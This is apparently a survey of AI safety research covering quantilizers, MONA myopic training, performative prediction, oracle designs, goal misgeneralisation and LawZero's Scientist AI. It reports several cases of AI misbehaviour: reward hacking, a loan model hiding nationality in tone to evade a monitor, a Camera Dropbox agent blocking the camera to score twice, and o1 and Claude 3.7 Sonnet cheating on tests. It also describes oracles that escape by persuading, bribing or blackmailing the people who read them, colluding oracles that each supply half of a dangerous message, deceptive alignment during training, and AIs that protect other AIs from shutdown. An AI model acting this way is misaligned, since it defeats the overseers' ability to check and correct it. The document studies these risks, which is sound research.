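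Carey then tested quantilizers in three games whose scores rewarded the wrong thing. In one, a simulated hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, but the designer wanted it to travel. A system trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than the maximiser at the intended task in all three games. Only the robot quantilizer with q = 1% did substantially better than plain imitation, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those was a pinball game, the only case where the theory offered a guarantee. These systems only approximated quantilizers, since they learned from samples of human play. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of a related idea still described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

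*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general reason to want some limit of this kind. The researchers analysed systems with a fixed objective that scores outcomes and only approximates what people want. Under their assumptions, random behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable system tends to cause a catastrophe. For example, a coding agent acting at random on an energy grid's software would rarely get a change accepted. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, but a developer would have to find that amount. The result applies to objectives that score outcomes, whereas training can also score actions without waiting for their consequences.

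### Rewarding one step at a time

Training is myopic, or short-sighted, if it rewards each action without counting the rewards that come later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a version at Google DeepMind called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step t to increase

r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number no greater than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces all the later terms with an overseer's judgement:

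r_t + approval_t.

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. The system can still learn to take useful first steps, but only if the overseer can see why they are useful.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues built three small environments where this could happen. In each one, they trained systems by both methods with the same rewards, so the comparison isolates the effect of looking ahead.

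In the first environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers repeated the comparison ten times with different random seeds.

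In the second environment, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same income and expenses left "very little disposable income". The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing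 the nationality did not affect its decisions.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives these results from the data released with the original work. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training, it cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

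These results depend on giving approval that isn't based on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the final decision. The hidden signals came back, because the model could now earn approval in the first step by influencing that copy. In Camera Dropbox, letting the agent optimise over more steps also made cheating more likely.

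### What happens to MONA as systems improve

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take only one step. The coding model, for example, could write a program that checks for the expected tests and prints the expected answers. A system can also gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. But steps must get smaller as systems grow more capable, because a more capable system can do more in each one. They acknowledge that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman system. Removing the reward for long-range plans also doesn't guarantee that a system has none, since it may have acquired aims elsewhere in its training.

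The overseer's approval that makes MONA safer also limits its performance. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, experts at first took its Move 37 for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to find such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. But they also prove that an ideal MONA system does at least as well as an expert, and may do better, if the approval correctly gives the future reward the expert would obtain after each action. They recommended against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose failures developers could still usually detect and fix.

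A practical system would also have to work with an imperfect source of approval. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The lack of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely accomplishes anything has few chances to cheat. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training could either restore the useful behaviour or bring back the cheating.

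## How a system that only answers questions can change the world

Developers can limit what a system is able to do, rather than how hard it searches. The strictest way is to make it an oracle, which only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined oracles as a way to keep control of an AI more intelligent than people, and found considerable difficulties with the approach. Researchers had found it harder than expected to give such a system safe goals, so the idea was to confine it whatever its goals were. Its developers would cut it off from the internet and machinery, leaving only a channel for questions and answers.

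People ask questions because they mean to act on the answers. A doctor changes a prescription or an investor sells shares. A system that only answers questions, known as an oracle, therefore affects the world through its readers, even if it is otherwise completely isolated. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists ways a capable oracle with aims of its own might exploit this, including bribery, blackmail and answers whose indirect effects lead to its release. It also mentions informal role-playing games in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk a supervisor into letting it out. The oracle player succeeded surprisingly often, despite having only human powers of persuasion.

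An oracle with no aims can also change the world if people believe its forecasts. Those forecasts may be perfectly accurate, which makes this case different from a plan that misleads its reviewer.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts change which roads people take. The influence can also make a prediction wrong, as when a driver brakes after a collision warning and avoids the crash. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions.

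Suppose that a forecaster publishes a probability p for some event, and that the true probability, once people have reacted, is f(p). The forecast is a fixed point if

f(p) = p,

which means that it is still correct after everyone has read it. There may be several fixed points, and they may describe very different futures.

A bank run example, simplified from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), shows why this matters. A newspaper's AI forecasts the chance that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If the newspaper publishes a figure below 50%, or nothing at all, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 50% or more, many of them panic and the chance is 98%. Forecasts of 10% and 98% are both fixed points, because either would be accurate once published.

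A common way to score forecasts is by squared error. At a fixed point p, the run happens with probability p and the error is (1 − p)². Otherwise the error is p². The expected squared error is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The expected error is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and less than a quarter of that, 0.0196, for the 98% forecast. If developers select a predictor for its accuracy on real outcomes, they therefore favour the 98% forecast, which causes the run.

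The score favours whichever future is more predictable, whether or not it is a disaster. In this example panic is more predictable than calm, but if the chance of a run among calm depositors were 1%, the calm forecast would score better.

### Which step rewards influence

A predictor can cause a bank run even if nobody rewarded it for doing so, and training on real outcomes doesn't always favour predictions that cause one. Separating four steps makes this clearer.

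| Step | Uses the results of its own published forecasts? | Favours 98% over 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a predictor to old records | No | No |
| Correcting each forecast towards what happened | Yes | No, but it may end at 98% |
| Trying several forecasts and keeping the best-scoring | Yes | Yes |
| A predictor that already seeks a high score choosing its forecast | No | Yes |

Ordinary retraining corrects each forecast toward what happened, treating the outcome as fixed. If the newspaper's AI starts at 30%, runs happen 10% of the time, and the updates pull its forecast down to 10%. If it starts at 60%, runs happen 98% of the time, and the updates pull it up to 98%. The starting point determines which forecast it ends up with, regardless of the 98% forecast's lower error. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if the model's influence is weak enough and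 the error measure is mathematically well behaved. Without those conditions, it may never settle. It can also settle on a model that is bad even by its own standard. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which such methods converge on the model with the largest expected error.

Trying several forecasts is different because it compares the results each one caused. Developers might publish the forecasts of several predictors and keep the predictor with the best record. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, some kinds of reinforcement learning do this inside a single system, by varying its forecasts and strengthening those that scored well. An automated search over training settings also does this if it judges each setting by its accumulated score. The comparison requires feedback from outcomes that the forecasts influenced. Without that feedback, training cannot favor "98%"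 for its better score. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes consequence-invariant training, which excludes such feedback and leaves any choice between fixed points to separate software with explicit, audited criteria.

The case in the last row of the table requires no feedback at the time of the forecast. A system that already aimed for a high score, and understood depositors well enough, could calculate that "98%" was the better choice. Removing outcome feedback removes one source of the problem, but it doesn't help if the predictor acquired that aim in another way.

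### Can a better scoring rule help?

Forecasters have long used proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Examples include squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models. This guarantee holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Most later work kept it.

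Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the true belief gets the best expected score when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome), there are situations where the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct once published, even though exactly one fixed point exists. The forecaster then scores best by publishing a number that differs from its true belief. In a version of a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event has a 70% chance of happening when the forecast is 50%, and every 10 points added to the forecast add 2 points to the true chance. The only honest forecast is 75%. But a forecast of 83%, which makes the true chance about 77%, has a slightly lower expected squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188). Exaggerating makes the forecast less accurate, but it also makes the event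 more certain and so easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that if people's reactions vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated patterns of influence. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities, on a scale where two forecasts that are certain of different outcomes are about 1.4 apart. The patterns were simple and linear, so the figure is only a rough guide to real cases.

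The researchers found a partial solution for questions with two possible outcomes. If there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast can influence the event, some scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But such a rule must attach exponentially higher stakes to some probabilities than to others, so a system trained on it might forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one-half. The rule also doesn't remove the bank's problem, because it still favours either the highest or the lowest of several fixed points. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022) constructed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but only for a particular model of two-outcome forecasts (*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*).

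A good record also does not prove that a forecaster is harmless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape events while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning that no efficient statistical test comparing the two would reveal a fault. The "98%" forecast would pass such tests too.

### Recommender systems

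Recommender systems, which choose the news, videos or products that people see, are the most familiar predictors that affect what they predict. A system that forecasts clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) investigated which training methods lead systems to make users more predictable. An incentive exists whenever changing the users would improve the system's score, and they call it hidden if the training method cannot respond to it.

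In a simple first test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best forecast was zero for both. However, forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave up immediate accuracy to make later predictions easier. The measure of error was unchanged, but the selection step could respond to effects that the ordinary updates could not.

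Myopic training was not a complete defence. In a second test, the researchers trained learners to consider only their immediate reward, in a game where cooperating lowered that reward but raised the next one. In three of five runs, a learner using Q-learning, a standard method, still cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The learner tended to repeat its actions, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the reward for cooperating one step earlier. Q-learning wrongly attributed that reward to the current action.

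Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service. At each step, a user of a given type arrived, a small neural network chose which type of article to display at the top, and the user clicked on something. Seeing an article made that type of user more interested in its topic. Users who liked the top article became more likely to return, and the others became less likely to. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without it. Population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed users' interests more than equally accurate ones trained without it, but at lower accuracy they changed them less.

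The proposed remedy rotated the learners among several copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Later work tried to measure the changes directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a method that learns how users' preferences respond to recommendations and predicts the shifts that a new recommender would cause. It then penalises shifts outside a range that the designers consider safe. Recommenders trained with the penalty stayed significantly closer to that range than those trained without it. However, the method infers preferences from behaviour, and there is no independent record of people's real preferences to check the results against. The designers must also decide which changes are acceptable, since some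 are legitimate, such as when a good argument changes someone's interests.

These experiments used simulated users, and Krueger and colleagues deliberately built the drift into their news service. The experiments show that a training method can exploit such drift, but they don't measure how much any real platform has changed its users. Real platforms do meet the necessary conditions, because they retrain on clicks that their own recommendations produced and choose between versions by comparing how users respond. Krueger and colleagues add that training on human feedback raises the same problem, because a system can earn better ratings by changing what its raters like.

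### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke looked for oracles that would be safe even under very pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and pursues reward, that escaping would bring it the greatest possible reward, and that some message it could write would persuade people to release it.

Their counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After each question, a random process decides, with some small probability, to hide the answer from everyone. The designers call this an erasure. An automatic system records the hidden answer, waits to see what happens in the world, and scores it. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is

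I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, and S is a proper scoring rule. An answer's effect on its readers never changes the reward, since there are no readers whenever the reward can differ from zero. The oracle does best by giving the value it would expect if nobody saw the answer. In the bank example it says 10%, and publishing that figure keeps depositors calm.

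The answer predicts what would happen if no one saw the forecast, so it can be wrong once the forecast is public. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was public, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. For a company that would have earned 6 without a public forecast, the network correctly learned to predict 6, but publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have matched the profit after it was published.

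This makes the design suitable for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want to act on the predictions and make them false, and a counterfactual oracle reports the risk as it would be if nobody acted on its prediction. The design also suits questions about things the forecast barely affects, such as the weather. It cannot predict how bad a city's traffic will be after drivers have seen the forecast.

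The question must also have an answer that a machine can score without human help. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure. Asking for a new drug is harder, because something would have to make and test the hidden design, which would again let the answer affect the world. People also must not put the same question to another oracle after an erasure, since the original oracle might then predict a world shaped by the other one's answer. Feedback is slow too. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, the designers get one score per hundred questions, and only once the outcome is known. The 2021 paper describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model, so people can read every answer.

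### Allowing only a few answers

A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. People act on the answer, then reward the oracle according to what happens.

This design can handle questions that a counterfactual oracle cannot, because people act on every answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of choosing a research project to fund. The funder pays for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The judgement can be entirely subjective, so nobody has to define success in advance.

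The design works badly when giving an answer can make it true. If the newspaper asks the oracle whether there will be a bank run, yes or no, "yes" will be right 98% of the time and "no" 90%, so an oracle rewarded for being right says yes. A list of shares has the same defect if investors buy whichever one the oracle picks. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions where the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers.

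The short list also rules out essays, computer code and most designs. Splitting a long answer into pieces might get round this. If five bits (32 possible answers) are safe, two oracles giving five bits each could together pick one of 1,024 answers. This is acceptable if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can only judge the whole, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain from the result. A single oracle could do the same over several questions, so its reward must never depend on what happens after the current question.

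The counterfactual design depends on the oracle pursuing the reward it was given. An oracle that learned a different aim during training would lose nothing by using its published answers to advance that aim. Restricting answers to a short list limits even such an oracle, at least for one answer at a time, but it rules out most of what people now ask chatbots to write.

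## Can goals arise inside a system trained for one task?

Designers cannot simply install a goal in a trained system, so a system trained for one task, such as an oracle, may learn a different goal from the one they rewarded. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a trained network might run its own search, aimed at something other than the score used in training.

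### How training could produce an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how the system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Training is an optimiser too, because it searches through possible weights, but the resulting network may just be a set of fixed routines. If the network itself searches in this way, it is a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser.

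The argument starts from the claim that hard, varied tasks reward search. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Chess players keep reaching positions that nobody has seen before, and a program that looks ahead can work out a move for each one. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a formula. Suppose a task comes in N varieties that each need different behaviour, and training can do a total amount P of optimisation. Building a search of strength x into the network uses up f(x) of that total. Training must divide the rest among the N varieties, but the search works at full strength on each of them. Each variety therefore gets

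(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and building a search of strength 50 uses 500 of it. With 5 varieties, each gets 200 without the search and 150 with it, so fixed routines do better. With 100 varieties, each gets 10 without the search and 55 with it, so search does better. The researchers acknowledge that this is a toy model. It assumes that the varieties have nothing in common, which favours search, since a routine learned in one chess position often helps in many others.

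Training may also fail to find a search algorithm, because it changes the weights in small steps that each improve the score, and half of a search algorithm may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues expected large networks, and networks with memory, to be more likely to learn one. A penalty on running time should make this less likely, because routines run faster than searches.

If a learned optimiser appears, its objective may differ from the one used in training. Training rewards depend only on the system's outputs, so they cannot distinguish between two objectives that produce the same outputs. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and the agent may learn whichever is easier to represent. The difference shows up only in new conditions. In a building with blue doors and red chairs,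 for example, the agent might navigate skilfully to a chair.

Each step is plausible but uncertain, and the 2019 paper presents it that way. The paper states with certainty that systems at the time did not produce dangerous learned optimisers. A footnote also expresses doubt about whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent, unsafe objective.

### Proxy goals in simple games

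Experiments have confirmed the step about mismatched objectives, at least in games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the end of the level. To test what it had learned, they then let it pass through the wall at the end. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave the highest value to standing just before the wall, so the system had learned two different substitutes for the coin.

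In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them. This looks like a small example of an instrumental goal, but the agent need not have reasoned that keys are useful. Training had rewarded key collecting so regularly that the agent kept doing it when it no longer helped.

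Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were. But both teams knew what to vary because they had created the ambiguity themselves. Developers of a real product would have to guess which features of their training data happen to occur together.

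These agents may not have had goals in any strong sense. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisers. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the coin agent's internal state does not represent the coin. A routine of running right and dodging obstacles would explain the agent's behaviour as well as a goal would.

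Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for something closer to preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then trained 96 of them again with a new target. Afterwards, they put every agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs. Training had not required agents to choose consistently between objects. Even so, when the researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, then for 89.73% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

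Preferences from the first stage also survived the second, even for features that the second target lacked. This matters because developers often make a specialised system by retraining an existing one. It is also hard to guess which feature an agent will prefer. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour. When Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, however, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

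### Look-ahead inside game-playing networks

Behaviour alone can't show whether a network searches, so other researchers examined one's internal workings. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. They removed the search program, leaving a network that takes in a position and assigns a probability to each legal move. They tested this network on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version could not.

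For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position, for example by adding a piece. They then copied the network's internal values for one square from the altered position into its calculation for the original. Replacing the values for the square where the network's move after the immediate one would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the altered square and the immediate move's landing square, the most influential square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. The later move's landing square should have no special importance if the network evaluated only the immediate move. A simple classifier could also identify that square from the internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

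The experiment followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly with the position. Leela is a favourable case for the theory because its network learned to reproduce the results of a real search program.

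Networks that play Sokoban provide a stronger test. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned by trial and error, without built-in search or a built-in model of how moves change the board. The researchers counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated their consequences and acted on them.

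The researchers could read from the network's internal values which direction it would later push each box. The planned routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network replaced blocked routes with others. The researchers then edited these plans in levels with a short and a long path by inserting the internal pattern for the long one. The agent followed the long path 98.8% of the time, and edits to box routes worked 80.6% of the time. Random patterns of similar size worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively. The plans also improved when the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving, as one would expect from a search with more time to run.

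Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They found that 59 of its 96 internal channels store the paths of boxes or of the player. Erasing the memory of 37 of these, chosen at random, cut the solve rate by 41.3%, while erasing that of the 37 other channels cut it by only 10.5%. They conclude that learned optimisers that act as agents exist, and that this one's objective differs slightly from its reward. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, but the values the network assigns to paths don't depend on their length. It usually takes the shorter path only because that one connects to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one.

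A network that searches may not act on what the search finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the winning move but its final output was a different, usually quieter move. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions. When the researchers pushed the network away from its learned preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of them. Much of its behaviour therefore came from learned preferences that overrode the search. Someone who predicted these moves from the search's objective would have been wrong.

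### From the board to the world

Like chess programs, the Sokoban network plans only about the game. Its plans consist of squares and four directions, so they can't include somebody switching off the computer, and training it to play Sokoban better would not favor adding that possibility. A system can therefore search internally, even with a slightly wrong objective, without having a preference about the outside world.

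Knowledge of the outside world helps with some narrow tasks. Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of a system that forecasts technology shares. News about AI would improve its forecasts, and might also let it work out what it is and how people trained it. They also suspected that a system trained to predict people, who pursue goals, could learn mechanisms that it might reuse to pursue goals of its own. A system that manages electricity in a data centre might need to represent the computers it runs on. If developers build a narrow system by retraining a language model, it starts with extensive knowledge of people, computers and AI, however narrow its new task is. A system's knowledge of the world therefore depends more on its training data and starting weights than on its range of outputs.

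A system that knows about its training may still have no reason to resist it. The worst case that Hubinger and colleagues describe is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to protect a different objective. They illustrate it with an agent that runs five times in a small grid and is trained only after the first two runs. Its developers reward it for going to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and to B on the rest, it reaches B three times.

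For this to happen, the agent must care about future runs, know what behavior training rewards, and expect training to end. A system that manages an investment fund for years might develop all three, but a protein-structure predictor scored on one sequence at a time has no evident reason to develop any of them. Hubinger and colleagues thought an objective that extends beyond the current round of training would most likely arise where the task required one. They suggested restricting training tasks and limiting what a system can learn about its own training, but doubted the latter would be possible for many advanced systems.

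### Does success at long tasks require wanting?

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bases his argument on the length of the task instead of the design of the network. Long real-world projects run into unforeseen obstacles, and a system that completes them reliably must notice each obstacle, get round it and return to the same target. Soares calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, without any claim about feelings. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. He adds that the target need not be the one the system's developers trained it to pursue, and that an attempt to shut the system down would be one more obstacle.

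Soares wrote this when language models were poor at long projects, and he saw that weakness and their apparent lack of desires as more or less the same fact. His argument therefore implies that models should develop desires as they get better at long projects. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the book's online material, similarly claims that as training makes AIs more effective, "they tend to get more driven". It notes that the length of the tasks they can complete has been growing exponentially. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a broken test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid it. Both are general-purpose models, and the cheating may have come from rewards that allowed it rather than from the length of the tasks. The argument applies to a narrow system only if its task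 is long and full of surprises, so it does not apply to a system that only predicts protein structures, however well it does so.

A system's persistence can also be limited to its task. Soares accepts that a chess engine wants checkmate in his sense, because it steers towards checkmate whatever the opponent does. But the engine does nothing to stop the opponent from leaving the room. This is less reassuring for a system that runs a business, because dealing with the people who might stop it is part of its task.

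Another objection is that competence may come from learned routines, or from a scaffold that tells a model to plan, act, review and repeat. Hubinger and colleagues thought routines had the advantage when developers spend far more computation on training a system than on running it. That advantage shrinks for models that reason at length before they answer. If the persistence comes from a scaffold, developers can inspect and remove the scaffold, but until they do, the whole system still behaves as Soares describes.

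The dispute is hard to settle because there is no agreed measure of how tool-like a system is. One critic of Soares gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that readers would prefer to a typical bookshop novel at least half the time. If AI could do this, the critic gave an 85% chance that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Another participant objected that the disagreement was all about what "tool-like" meant, which nobody knew how to measure.

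*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes measuring how much of its ability a model uses towards a given goal, which separates a lack of drive from a lack of skill. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reply that no such measure can be objective, because the result depends on how the researcher describes the goal. For example, a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese or any food. This is a serious problem for a universal scale of goal-directedness but a smaller one for predicting behaviour, since Brown and Young's scores predicted what their agents would do without settling which goals the agents "really" had.

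### What would count as evidence

A direct test of Soares's claim would compare systems with similar skills, some trained on short tasks and others on long ones. Researchers could present both groups with obstacles unrelated to the task, such as an instruction to stop or a notice of retraining. If the systems trained on long tasks worked around these more often, that would support the claim. If those systems overcame ordinary obstacles but stopped when told to, that would count against it.

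Researchers could also look inside a narrow system for representations of its operators or its training, then edit them as Bush and colleagues edited Sokoban plans. If the edits changed how the system responded to oversight, its knowledge of them would be affecting its choices. If the edits changed nothing, the system might have that knowledge without acting on it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with this kind of internal examination, but in language-model agents rather than narrow systems.

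Failing to find a goal inside a network would be much weaker evidence than finding one. The coin agent looked perfectly aligned until researchers moved the coin. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels in a network that only pushes boxes, and a larger network would have many more places where researchers could overlook a goal.

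## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without a stake in outcomes

Since nobody can reliably check a finished network for goals, developers could try to train one in which goals are unlikely to form. LawZero's Scientist AI is a detailed design for doing this, inspired by an idealised theoretical scientist who tries to explain the data and has no preference about how the world turns out. In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* described the design without equations, as a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues presented a formal safety argument for it in July 2026.

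The design responds to how developers train chatbots. They first train a network to predict human text, then reward it for answers that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues argue that both stages can give the network aims that nobody chose. People write to persuade, impress or protect themselves, and a network that imitates their text may imitate those aims too. The reward then favours anything that wins the evaluator's approval, including flattery.

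In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Bengio cited experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. This doesn't obviously earn a system any reward, but people often protect their own kind, so he suspects the systems learned it from human text. The evidence is indirect, since later training might have produced the same behaviour in some less obvious way.

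Scientist AI would use the same kinds of network and the same raw text as a chatbot, but LawZero changes how it presents the text to the network and what the training score measures.

### From "X" to "someone claimed X"

The first step is to rewrite the training text. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain source said so on a certain date. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs that have been run, and proven statements go in as facts, in a visibly different format. Nearly everything else goes in as a claim, including statements in scientific papers. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, called this a "truthification pipeline" because it turns a doubtful statement into a true one about who said it. The 2026 paper specifies what the rewriting must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

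Fornasiere and colleagues imagine somebody flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A language model trained on that text would become more likely to repeat it, whereas Scientist AI would mainly learn more about the people who say such things.

The second step is to make truth a latent variable, which the system never observes directly and has to infer. When a record shows that someone claimed X, the system must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation, alongside others such as the speaker's motives. Without this step, rewriting would only produce a better imitator that predicts who will say what.

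Suppose, for example, that a new drug has a 20% chance of working. Its manufacturer would announce success 90% of the time if the drug worked and 60% of the time if it didn't. After such an announcement, the probability that the drug works is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

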